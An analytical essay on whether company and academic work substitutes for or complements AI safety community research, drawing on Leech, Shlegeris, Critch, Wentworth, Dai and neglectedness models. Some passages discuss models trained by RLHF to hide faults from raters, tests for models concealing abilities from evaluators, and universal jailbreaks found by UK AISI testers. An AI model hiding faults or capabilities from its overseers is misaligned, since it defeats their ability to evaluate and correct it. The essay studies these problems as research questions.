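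If takeoff is fast, the danger of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems will show up first in products that don't threaten anyone's survival, and companies will assign many people to work on them. Shlegeris expected users to notice even slight misalignment, and gave Facebook's news feed as an example. He thought most machine-learning researchers agreed, largely from using it themselves, that it optimised for clicks in a way people disliked.

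A researcher who expects a fast takeoff can pick an unsolved technical problem and work on it. One who expects a slow takeoff also has to predict what will be obvious to whom, and when, and then work on whatever companies won't handle by default. Shlegeris compares this to collaborating across time with the much larger group of researchers who will eventually have to align powerful systems and may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead.

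This changed how Shlegeris saw some of the community's best-known ideas. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI model, developers train a new model to give equally good answers alone, and the cycle repeats with the new model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Shlegeris had once thought only people preoccupied with alignment would come up with such methods, but by 2022 he expected developers to use simple versions of them anyway, because anyone with a good AI system would naturally use it to help check the next one.

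Shlegeris's slogan for this, which he called slightly exaggerated, was "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". He meant that Paul Christiano, who proposed IDA, and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, had mostly been working out the natural limits of things developers would do anyway. If so, outside work is a close substitute for inventing the simple versions of these methods but a poorer one for studying their limits, since he wasn't sure developers would ever push the methods that far.

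One reader replied that outsiders were already doing most alignment research, by most reasonable definitions of alignment. The reader acknowledged that a narrower definition might give a different answer, but thought it circular to count only work by people worried about existential risk.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga goes further than Shlegeris and argues that developers are already largely succeeding at getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Agarriga finds current models nice and somewhat naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old", and contrasts this with the classic worry that training a system on a rough proxy for human wishes would leave it valuing something else. Agarriga is fairly but not fully convinced. If the pattern holds for much more capable models, the community has little left to do on this part of the problem.

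### Critch's forecasts and how they have fared

Andrew Critch's 2020 scores for ten research areas offer a way to check whether outside work is filling the gaps. Critch measures neglect by how much technical progress is missing, so an area with thousands of researchers and few results would still count as neglected. Attention, which he calls "buzz", matters only because it can predict later progress.

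On average, the ten areas score 6.5 out of 10 for neglect in 2015, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.8 in the forecast for 2030. Critch forecasts that neglect will fall as much in the five areas he rates as most helpful for preventing an existential catastrophe as in the other five, by an average of 1.8 points between 2020 and 2030.

The table shows four of the areas. The 2026 scores are estimates based on neglect falling at a steady rate from Critch's 2020 score to his forecast.

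| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2026, at a steady rate | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Robustness | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Accountability (making it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do) | 8 | 7 | 5.8 | 5 |

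Critch gives largely commercial reasons for the first three falls. Advertisers had always needed to model what people want. Technology companies can't release products that fail in unfamiliar conditions. And he expected many companies to find that they couldn't improve their products quickly without understanding how their models worked. But he expected little change in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent and make decisions. He thought one small institute produced about half of the world's progress there, and forecast that the field's neglect would fall only from 8 to 7.

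There is no agreed way to score progress against need, so a check in 2026 can only be rough. Preference learning fits the forecast best. Companies now train the leading chatbots on people's ratings of answers, which has become a basic part of making a product people want to use. But chatbots still sometimes flatter their users, which suggests that a score near zero is too generous. Robustness has also improved for commercial reasons, though users can still get models to break their rules with unusual requests.

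Critch seems to have been right about who would do interpretability work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published research on how their own models work internally. But developers still can't reliably tell what a leading model is aiming at by looking inside it, so his forecast that interpretability's neglect score would fall to 2 by 2030 looks optimistic.

On accountability, Critch complained in 2020 that almost no public rules governed what a company could build in its own laboratory. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report some serious risks. Those laws create demand for accountability methods, but they don't produce the technical progress that the score measures.

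How far these forecasts support the case for substitution depends on which areas matter. Critch gives robustness and preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, partly because he thinks progress in them mostly speeds up the release of products, a claim others dispute. By his scores, then, the two areas that companies have served best were never of much use to the community. But he acknowledges that his low opinion of preference learning is unpopular. Someone who thinks preference learning is central to alignment should conclude that companies have taken over a large part of the community's job.

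### Whether any of this should change priorities

Leech asked whether his estimate should lower AI safety's priority as a cause, and answered "Probably not". Even counting the academics, he thought the field was tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities, and highly neglected relative to its importance. The invented figures above support the same conclusion. With them, the value of the next researcher falls by a factor of about 2.6, while 80,000 Hours, in its 2016 ranking, scored AI as over a thousand times more promising than the cause in last place. That correction could reorder causes with similar scores, but it would leave AI far ahead of causes that scored much lower.

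Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, objected more generally that nearly every cause benefits from work people do for other reasons. Another reader gave the example of animal welfare, which we wouldn't call well served just because many academics study animals. If indirect help multiplies the effective workforce of every cause by the same factor, it lowers all their marginal values equally and their ranking stays the same.

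Todd expected the correction to be larger for causes that look very small. If two fields each receive help equivalent to 171 researchers, marginal value falls by 61% in a field with 110 people of its own, but by only 1.5% in a field with 11,000. Todd therefore thought counting indirect work probably makes AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to other tiny fields.

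Leech accepted that uniform spillovers would leave the ranking of causes unchanged, but replied that the absolute level still matters because people in AI safety need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming. Todd's argument is about choosing a cause, which depends only on relative neglect. Someone who has already chosen AI safety still has to decide which job to do, and that depends on how many people will arrive and what they will work on. If thousands of academics and engineers are about to work on robustness, a safety researcher should probably do something else, even if other causes get just as much outside help.

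Greater confidence in outside work can also change which cause people choose. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was pretty sure that alignment would be solved by default. Others kept telling this researcher to carry on because of the remaining 1% chance that it wouldn't be. The post grants that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should react when their top priority becomes perhaps a hundred times less important.

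The hundredfold drop requires near certainty that companies will solve alignment. If community work is worthless when they solve it and keeps its full value when they don't, being 99% sure that they will solve it cuts the work's expected value by a factor of 100. Being 80% sure cuts it only by a factor of five.

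## The case that outside work leaves the main gap open

Some people expect companies and universities to do a great deal of alignment research but miss the parts that matter most. They give four main reasons. Outside researchers are pursuing different goals. Safety needs several things at once, and outsiders supply only some of them. Customers reward companies for fixing visible faults. And solving the problems that leaders understand may bring dangerous systems to market sooner. People often give these reasons together, but each has different consequences for the value of the community's work.

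### Work aimed at something else

In his 2020 reply to Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Buck Shlegeris said that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else probably won't help much with some of the core problems. He also thought that most senior researchers in academia had little useful to say about long-term alignment. He guessed that the community did about 70% of all safety work, weighted by value, though he thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about how much academics contribute.

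That guess implies a relevance factor, s, of about 0.0005, which means the work of about 2,000 academics would be worth that of one community researcher. If the community does 70% of the work by value, outsiders do 30%, or 0.43 units for each of the community's. The review Leech cites includes roughly 110 researchers, so outside work would be worth that of about 47 more. Dividing 47 by the 84,000 to 103,000 academics gives the value of s.

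This s is tiny partly because most AI academics do no work related to safety. If the same 47 were divided among only the 855 relevant academics in the earlier invented example, each would be worth about 5.5% of a community researcher. The discount would then be 94.5%, compared with Leech's 80%.

Even on Shlegeris's figure, outside work is still a substitute for community work, though a weak one. It lowers the marginal value of community work by 30% compared with no outside work. For the reduction to reach 50%, outside work would have to grow to 2.3 times its current size while community work stayed constant.

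A reply to Shlegeris's 2022 post on takeoff speeds takes a more extreme view. In its example, engineers notice a self-driving car gaming their measures of good driving and fix it with 1,001 separate patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The patches are useful only for cars. If all industrial safety work is like this, it has only the name in common with the community's work, and s is zero.

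One of Leech's readers expected general AI research to bring less and less progress on problems outside its main topics, because a field branches out as it grows. That would make s fall as outside work grows, so doubling the number of academics would add the equivalent of fewer than another 47 researchers. But the same reader also expected better models, tools and methods from mainstream research to make dedicated alignment work easier, which would make the two complements.

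Another reader asked how much value an academic's work on a relevant topic loses if the academic has never heard of the danger. The loss might be 10%, but 98% wouldn't be very surprising either. If it is 98%, an academic who starts working with the danger in mind raises the value of their work from 2% of its potential to 100%, which adds as much value as 49 more academics who have never heard of the danger would. The reader concluded that the community should try to change why academics do this research rather than ignore them.

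Focus may matter less than this. Leech had assumed that general research skill carries over to alignment fairly well. Another participant in the discussion thought that deep mathematical or philosophical advances tend to come by luck to people with academic freedom. They also thought that only the engineers who build an advanced system will know how to make it safe. On this view, the Wright brothers couldn't have said much about the safety of a modern jet.

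The 70% figure is one researcher's impression. It includes work that companies paid for, because Leech counted the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as part of the community. It also describes the years before chatbots became popular, when companies had much less reason to care about alignment than they do now.

### Parts that safety can't do without

Leech's headcount adds up relevant work regardless of which problem it addresses. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* pointed out that this is fine only when one area can replace another. Debate and amplification do much the same job, so if one of them works, it hardly matters that everybody has neglected the other. Alignment and robustness can't replace each other, because a system has to have the right aims and also act on them reliably in unfamiliar conditions.

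The commenter thought the two halves of alignment might also both be necessary. Outer alignment means that training rewards the behaviour people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues what training rewarded. Leech agreed, and added that a lot of progress on designing rewards without matching progress on inner alignment could leave people worse off, because better ways of designing rewards also make systems more capable.

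A longer list of necessary parts appears in the work of Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They wrote it for the UK's AI Security Institute. In their scheme, debate delivers outer alignment only with three additions:

- **Exploration guarantees:** evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that training would reward, so as to stop training from reinforcing them.
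- **No obfuscated arguments:** a form of debate that a model can't win with a false argument whose flaw neither side could find with a realistic amount of computation.
- **Good human input:** human judgments reliable enough that correct answers usually earn the reward.

Developers would also have to keep training the system while it is in use, and use it only where a few mistakes can't do much damage. UK AISI believes a new form of debate deals with obfuscated arguments if a further mathematical assumption holds. The institute doesn't know how to get exploration guarantees, and calls this a major gap.

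Companies may well adopt simple forms of debate for their own reasons, as Shlegeris expected. That would make work on the missing parts more valuable. Suppose the chance that somebody gets debate to work is 50%, the chance for exploration guarantees is 20%, and the chance for each of the other two parts is 50%, all independent. The chance of getting all four is then 2.5%. Work that raises the chance for exploration guarantees by ten percentage points adds 1.25 points to the total. If companies first raise the chance for debate to 90%, the same work adds 2.25 points, 1.8 times as much. The parts are complements here because their chances are multiplied to give the probability of success, with no logarithm applied.

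But anyone in the community who was working on debate can contribute less than before, since only ten points remain to be gained there. So the argument is a reason to move to work that outsiders neglect, but it doesn't show that work keeps its value once outsiders have started doing it.

It also assumes that there is only one route to safety, when nobody knows how many there are. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could combine the argument from debate with independent ones, based on tests of a model's behaviour or on study of its internals, and make a decent case even if each argument has flaws. If companies make good progress on a separate route, safety no longer depends on exploration guarantees, so they become less valuable. Separate routes are therefore substitutes, even though the parts of any one route are complements.

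### Faults that customers can't see

In another reply to Shlegeris's 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted that many alignment problems would arise early, in ordinary products, but doubted that anyone would see them. He argued that, by default, developers train systems to conceal problems. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This rewards a model for looking good to raters, who can't tell a well-hidden fault from no fault.

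Shlegeris answered that users had noticed the faults in Facebook's news feed, his example, and that small AI catastrophes would probably make the danger more obvious too. He said more people worried about AI taking over in 2022 than five years earlier because they had seen AI do impressive things, even though they wouldn't have called those things impossible beforehand.

Wentworth thought this account left out what happens next. If users dislike a feed that chases clicks, Facebook has a reason to change it, so the fault doesn't last. A feed that shows people only opinions they share can last longer, because each user likes what they see. But that fault is still partly visible, since people can see the harm it does to others, and Facebook came under pressure to fix it too. The faults that last are the ones nobody notices or nobody connects with the feed. Fixing a visible fault can also create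 a hidden one. In Wentworth's example, Facebook responded to misinformation by promoting official accounts, which are sometimes wrong themselves. Those errors are harder to spot because most other official sources repeat them.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, considers a similar objection in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He accepts that RLHF can produce behaviour that only looks fine. But researchers can still train models without it, or train them on weak judges' ratings and have stronger judges check the results. Christiano thinks this makes realistic examples of the problem easier to study. He also doubts that visible faults would have pushed companies into deeper repairs without RLHF, since companies could have hidden most of those faults with cruder methods.

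Christiano's reply argues convincingly that researchers can find hidden faults if they look for them. It does less to answer Wentworth's point about incentives, because someone still has to fund the search and customers won't demand it. The two also agree more than they seem to. If Christiano is right that companies would have covered up most visible faults anyway, there is little reason to expect the market to fix the rest.

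The effect on neglectedness depends on which half of Wentworth's claim is true. If commercial work only leaves hidden faults alone, then it shares just a label with the community's work on those faults, which is worth as much as before. If commercial work also creates hidden faults, the community has more to find, and the marginal value of its work rises. Commercial work is then a complement by the cross-derivative test, even though it does damage. Shlegeris's prediction suggests that the marginal value would fall instead, because companies that notice a fault will put their own people on it. Experiments on whether training hides faults would help settle this more than headcounts would.

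### Problems that hold up a release

The last argument is that outside work can do harm even when it succeeds and hides nothing. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release a system until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system before they are solved.

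Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe because, like work on making AI more capable, it brings forward the release date and leaves less time for illegible problems. Illegible problems also tend to be neglected, since researchers and funders often can't see the problems that leaders can't see. He recommends making these problems legible over trying to solve them directly, because developers are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

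Outside work can make everyone less safe without making an additional safety researcher more valuable. Suppose 1,000 people work on illegible problems, and extra outside work on legible ones moves a release from ten years away to five. The 1,000 then have 5,000 person-years before the release instead of 10,000. With logarithmic returns, each person-year is worth twice as much, but a new recruit has half as many years to work, so the recruit's total contribution stays the same. Under the square-root rule, it falls by about 29%.

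Outside work does complement community work that makes a problem legible to leaders, provided that leaders really do wait when they have good reason to. If they already have nine good reasons to delay a release, a tenth changes little. But once companies have dealt with those nine, the tenth may be the only reason left to wait.

Dai anticipated the objection, which Dai attributed to Christiano, that solving a legible problem may be a step towards solving a less legible one. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align models too capable for people to supervise directly. RLHF would then be worth developing for the knowledge and skills it builds. Dai questioned how strong this dependency was, and asked whether there might be even less legible problems that were safer to work on.

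Christiano makes the case in more detail, arguing that debate and several other proposals use the same technical ingredients as RLHF, and that it is hard to persuade people to study how a method will fail before anyone has tried it. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic in the discussion thought the harm was far greater, arguing that RLHF was the main thing that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would soon have found out how good these models were anyway.

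Many replies to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* disputed the premise that leaders would delay a release over safety problems. One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone clearly showed them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai responded by limiting the argument to problems that would actually delay a release. The logic then holds, but the argument may apply to very few problems. Dai's examples were chatbots that help people build biological weapons or announce that they want humanity to go extinct.

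A more specific reply concerned Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted the post. Carlsmith was going to work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because this document was poor, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with worse guidance. The commenter also observed that problems usually become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. Avoiding legible problems would therefore mean leaving each one just as work on it became productive.

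Wentworth, who also replied, cared less about timing. He thought progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and his main example was again RLHF.

The most useful reply came from a reader who thought the idea wasn't new. In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris had asked what technical research he could do now that would improve a company's alignment plan when it was close to building transformative AI, which also means looking for problems that companies aren't yet working on. The reader concluded that Dai and researchers like Shlegeris may both prefer neglected problems, but that they disagree about which problems companies will recognise in time. Dai thinks many philosophical questions will stay obscure, while others expect most alignment failures to become obvious as AI improves. A better theory of alignment won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what executives will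 notice.

Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, suggests a way to avoid having to predict this. The community could convince leaders, without explaining each obscure problem, that there are probably important problems they can't see, and that it is therefore risky to release a system just because the known problems look solved.

### Irrelevant work and complementary work

If what companies do is irrelevant to the real problem, their growth doesn't change the value of the community's work. People sometimes argue that the community's work matters more than ever because companies ignore the real problem, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

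To argue that the community's work matters more than before, you need to name a part of it that outside work has made more useful. Exploration guarantees could qualify if companies get debate working, and so could the search for hidden faults if commercial training is producing more of them. These claims require more to be true than the claim that outside work is irrelevant, because they depend on outsiders continuing to do one part of the job and not the other. If companies start working on exploration guarantees, for example, the extra value of the community's work on them disappears.

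The two claims also call for different decisions. A funder who thinks company safety work is irrelevant has no reason to change a budget when companies hire another thousand engineers, but one who thinks it is a complement should find out what those engineers will build and fund whatever else is needed for it to work.

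## The case for estimating marginal value directly

Arguments about substitutes and complements usually begin by counting how much outside work there is, which Trevor Levin thinks is a poor place to start. In an EA Forum post, he called the concept of neglectedness "a disaster for EA", though he admitted this was hyperbole. He had often heard people reject a project because "that's not neglected", without looking at what the existing projects were doing.

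Levin considers headcount only a rough sign of tractability, by which he means how much progress extra resources would bring now. A crowded field has probably used up its best ideas unless its members spend their money badly, as they often do. The standard formula then replaces one hard question with two, because an analyst has to guess how much of the problem a percentage increase in resources would solve and decide how to count resources that go to inefficient projects.

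Levin gives examples of successes in crowded fields. The world spends over $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported work on protein design that won a Nobel Prize. Plenty of people work in US politics, but effective altruists have outdone established organisations at polling and testing campaign messages.

One reader replied that these examples prove nothing either way, because every neglected field is part of a crowded one, and that neglectedness is useful for narrowing down where in a field the good opportunity lies. Another thought people draw the boundary in the wrong place. For example, information security in the US government gets a fair amount of attention, but security standards for the data centres that train leading AI models get little. These replies show that the concept is still useful, but they also support much of Levin's practical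 point, since you can find a gap inside a crowded field only by looking at the field in detail.

Levin also points out that a newcomer may be a "force multiplier" who makes everyone else's work more effective. If returns are logarithmic and a newcomer builds a tool that makes everyone in the field 5% more productive, that contribution is worth about five ordinary recruits in a field of 100 people and about 49 in a field of 1,000. The ratio grows because an ordinary recruit adds only a tenth as much value in the larger field, while the toolmaker adds the same amount in either. Helping 1,000 people is harder than helping 100, but software and shared data can reach both groups at similar cost.

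### What other people's choices reveal

People who fund or staff a field usually have reasons for choosing it, and those reasons affect what neglect can tell you. Another post on the EA Forum sets out a simple model of this. It assumes that a cause's total impact is its merit multiplied by the logarithm of its resources, so that:

Marginal impact = (m + u) ÷ r

Here m is the merit you know about, u is the merit you don't know about, which may be negative, and r is the resources others already provide. Merit combines importance and tractability. If other funders choose causes at random, r gives you no information about u. Your best guess at u is then zero and your best guess at marginal impact is m/r, so neglect raises marginal impact as the standard formula assumes.

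Now suppose the other funders share your values, know more than you do and put each dollar where it does the most good. They will move money until the marginal impact is the same in every cause they fund. Say you judge two causes to have a merit of 10 each, but one receives 100 units of resources and the other 50. The standard formula gives a marginal impact of 0.2 for the less-funded cause and 0.1 for the other. But if the funders know that the true merits are about 6.7 and 13.3, the marginal impact is 0.133 in both, and extra money does no more good in the less-funded cause. A cause that such funders leave with nothing is probably not worth funding.

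Real funders are only partly informed and only partly agree with you, so neglect usually has some predictive value. It has the least when the other funders are most like you. If the safety community's main donors have all examined a research idea and declined it, its lack of money is a weak argument for funding it.

Neglect is more informative when it comes from a difference in values. In the model, if that difference is unrelated to the cause's merit, the neglect it explains predicts marginal impact as well as it would if funders chose at random. This is a precise version of 80,000 Hours' advice to look for problems that others neglect for bad reasons.

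We can extend the model by supposing that well-informed funders give a cause only a fraction v of the weight that you give it. They stop adding money when v × (m + u)/r falls to L, the level they can get elsewhere. By your values, the marginal impact at that point is L/v. If they give the cause a tenth of the weight you do, the next dollar is worth ten times as much there as in a cause that you and they value equally. This result doesn't depend on the cause's headcount or merit, because the funders have already taken both into account.

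AI companies fit this description fairly well. They know more about their own models than almost anyone outside, but they have to satisfy customers and investors, who care more about next year's product than about a small chance of catastrophe. So what you can infer from a company's neglect of some work depends on whether success would have been profitable.

Suppose someone proposes a cheap way to stop chatbots making up facts, and no company uses it. Companies would make a lot of money from a working version, so they have most likely tried something similar and it failed. Suppose instead that no company is studying whether future models might deceive their developers in situations that customers will never encounter. Little revenue depends on the answer, so the neglect is much weaker evidence about whether the research would work. A community researcher should be suspicious of the first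 kind of gap but take the second seriously, even if companies employ thousands of people on work they call safety.

The extension exaggerates the contrast. Some staff at AI companies chose their jobs to prevent catastrophe, and companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters, so v is well above zero for some of this work. Companies also miss profitable ideas. The model also treats an outside dollar as a perfect substitute for one of yours, which rules out complements.

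### When returns rise

The model assumes diminishing returns, but you can't tell from a count of resources whether returns are diminishing, because returns curves differ in scale and shape, as *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) argues.

Returns can rise for several reasons, and AI safety has possible examples of each. Some work produces nothing useful until the initial set-up is done, such as building a laboratory or passing a law. *A cause can be too neglected* therefore recommends judging a cause by the impact it could have after the set-up. Other work becomes more valuable as more people adopt the result. Feng gives AI safety laws as an example, since a common standard is more effective when more countries use it. Some problems also yield most of their value at the end. *Against neglectedness* suggests that building a friendly AI could be one of these, if any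 deviation from the right design might still lead to disaster. In that case, each contribution is worth as much as any other, however many people have already contributed.

Thresholds cause the most trouble for neglectedness reasoning. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer trying to move a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the last one's results would never hire anybody. They think many social changes work like this. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. *Replace Neglectedness* similarly argues that if everybody joins whichever good cause has the smallest crowd, no protest becomes large enough to matter.

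Broi agrees in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that effective altruists may overlook such cases, but observes that people rarely know where a threshold lies. They therefore have to consider the expected return, which may still diminish. Suppose a campaign for an AI law will succeed after somewhere between 1 and 100 units of work, with each number equally likely. At the start, each unit has a 1% chance of being the one that gets the law passed, so expected returns are constant. They would diminish if low thresholds were more likely than high ones.

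Once the campaign has used 50 units without passing the law, the threshold must be one of the remaining 50 numbers, so the next unit has a 2% chance of success. After 90 units, the chance is 10%. Here other people's past work makes the next contribution more valuable, the opposite of what neglectedness reasoning predicts. But this holds only if a threshold exists within that range, and repeated failure is also evidence that it doesn't.

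Thresholds are a problem for direct estimates too. Côté and Steuwer mainly criticize charity evaluators who estimate marginal value directly but assume that the next dollar will achieve about as much as recent ones. To do better, an evaluator needs to know what several different amounts of work would achieve. That information is usually missing, so evaluators who stop relying on headcounts still have to guess how value changes with the amount of work.

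### Leverage

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to describe a problem without assuming diminishing returns. They define leverage as the progress made by the next unit of work, divided by the average progress per unit over the whole job:

Leverage = (progress from the next unit of work) ÷ (total progress needed ÷ total work needed)

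Suppose a problem would take 10,000 person-years to solve, so the average person-year solves 0.01% of it. If the next person-year would solve 0.03%, leverage is 3, so easier-than-average work is still available. As people do more work, leverage falls if returns diminish, stays at 1 if they are constant, and rises if they increase.

Leverage also avoids an oddity in the standard formula. If returns are constant, doubling a field's staff doubles its measured solvability, even though the problem has gotten no easier.

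MacAskill and colleagues present leverage as an alternative and call the older definitions "perfectly sensible", whereas *Replace Neglectedness* calls for dropping neglectedness altogether. That proposal would improve how people talk about crowded problems, but it wouldn't make the problems easier to evaluate. To calculate leverage, you already need to know what the next unit of work would achieve, which is what you were trying to find out. You also need to know how much work a complete solution would take, and nobody knows that for AI safety.

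### What a count is still good for

A headcount's great advantage is that it takes little effort. Somebody choosing among hundreds of problems can't study every project in each, but a count can show where to look first. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* uses it in roughly this way. Lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year, but before 2024 it attracted only $10 million to $15 million of philanthropic money annually. Malaria and tuberculosis, which have similar health burdens, attracted a hundred times more. That comparison made lead look promising, and evidence that governments could reduce exposure helped make the case for a fund.

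Coefficient Giving still prefers neglected causes, all else equal, but now says that "a cause doesn't need to be neglected" for it to get involved. It has found good opportunities in crowded fields when the problem was important enough, and over the past decade it has come to give more weight to importance than to the other factors.

A headcount can also help you judge whether somebody else is about to do the work, though it is only a clue. One of Levin's critics imagined that many think tanks were already planning to poll the public about AI safety and that many donors wanted to pay for it. Polling could then be important and easy, but another donor would still add almost nothing. Levin conceded that whether somebody else will do the work seems quite relevant. Any estimate of marginal value should include it, but people who look only at how well a project would go tend to forget it.

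Defenders of neglectedness also say that returns to research diminish on average. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A sceptic replied that each doubling now adds far more transistors, so a researcher adds about 58,000 times as many a year as one did then. Whether returns have diminished depends on whether you count doublings or transistors.

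For AI safety, the defenders have the better argument, at least in the long run. Returns should be measured in percentage points of risk reduced, and the probability of catastrophe can't fall below zero. Returns therefore can't keep rising indefinitely, though they could rise for years in a young field.

### Estimating what a doubling would achieve

It is very hard to say how much good another $1,000 would do for AI safety. People often find it easier to imagine the effect of a doubling of funding, and easier still if they choose one kind of work and can identify the people doing it.

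Take tests for whether a model is hiding its abilities from the people evaluating it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people in the safety community work on such tests. An estimate for doubling their number over three years might have three parts:

- **A better test:** the 50 extra people raise the chance that a reliable test exists in time by 30 percentage points, compared with what everybody will do without them.
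- **Use:** if a reliable test exists, there is a 40% chance that the leading developers run it and act on the results.
- **Effect:** if they do, the probability of catastrophe falls by 0.2 percentage points.

Multiplying these gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.024 percentage points. Divided among 50 people, that is about 0.0005 points each.

This average slightly understates the value of the first person to join. A reader of *Against neglectedness* gave the example of a village where everyone has received $2,000 in aid. Another $1,000 each would add 3 units of wellbeing, and the $1,000 after that would add 2. The average over this doubling is 2.5 units per $1,000, which understates the value of the first payment. If returns are logarithmic, the next person to join adds about 1.4 times as much value as the average person in a doubling.

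Suppose companies assign 450 engineers to testing. A headcount that treated them as full substitutes would cut the value of the next community researcher to a tenth. A direct estimate is based on what the engineers would do. Suppose they would probably build a reliable test anyway, so the community's 50 recruits raise the chance of having one by only 10 points. But the engineers' presence may also make developers twice as likely to run the test and act on it, raising that chance to 80%. The recruits are then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.016 points, two-thirds of what they were worth before. The estimate includes both effects of the engineers, who substitute for the community's work on building the test but make the test more likely to be used.

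All of these figures are guesses, and an analyst who already likes a project can easily choose numbers that favour it, whereas a headcount is harder to manipulate. One safeguard is to repeat the exercise for five extra people and for 200. If five would achieve nothing and 200 would achieve a lot, there is probably a threshold, and somebody should try to recruit a whole team. Another safeguard is to make the estimate for a particular person, since 80,000 Hours thinks that personal fit can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes.

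The effect on the probability of catastrophe is the least certain of the three figures, but it cancels out of the comparison because it is the same before and after the engineers arrive, unless they also build other safeguards against the same danger. Two people whose estimates of how much such a test would reduce the risk differ by a factor of 100 can still agree that the engineers have cut the value of the community's testing work by a third.

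## Whether industry reliability work substitutes for safety research

Some of what companies call safety is reliability work, which makes AI products do what customers expect by reducing errors, made-up facts and shortcuts on tasks. In 2020 Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed about the value of one branch of this work, robustness research. Critch had given it one of his lowest scores for helpfulness.

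Critch expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to sell, so better methods would lead to earlier releases without making the released systems more reliable. In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as the system's speed. With better methods, a company would then release a more reliable but slightly slower system.

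### Two rules for releasing a system

Suppose a system scores 70 for reliability and 40 for speed, and ordinary methods raise both scores by 5 points a year. Under Critch's rule, the company waits to release the system until reliability reaches 90. Under Christiano's, it waits until the two scores add up to 150. Under either rule, the company releases the system after four years, with 90 for reliability and 60 for speed. The table shows what changes if better methods raise reliability by 10 points a year instead of 5.

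| Release rule | Methods | Years until release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 90 | Ordinary | 4 | 90 | 60 |
| Reliability of 90 | Better | 2 | 90 | 50 |
| Total of 150 | Ordinary | 4 | 90 | 60 |
| Total of 150 | Better | 2.7 | 97 | 53 |

If the reliability score is the percentage of tasks the system gets right, better methods leave the failure rate at 10% under Critch's rule and cut it to about 3% under Christiano's. They also bring the release forward by two years under Critch's rule and by 16 months under Christiano's.

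Critch knew that treating reliability as the only factor was a simplification, but he thought it was roughly correct because reliability was "a strongly dominant factor" in real decisions. The calculation supports his view if he is right about the weights. If a point of speed counts only a tenth as much as a point of reliability, the same better methods raise reliability at release from 90 to 91 and bring the release forward by about 23 months.

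Under Christiano's rule, robustness work by company engineers and by community researchers adds to the same score. The two are substitutes, so the researchers' work loses value as companies hire more engineers. Under Critch's rule, the researchers' work never had much direct safety value. Both rules therefore give researchers a reason to avoid robustness, but only under Christiano's is that reason good news, because it means companies are already doing valuable safety work.

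One piece of evidence fits Christiano's rule better. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) check new models for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That shouldn't happen if companies release every model at the same level of reliability. But companies may have raised the level because their models had become more dangerous, or because a government had started testing them, and either would look much the same from outside. The testers also found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

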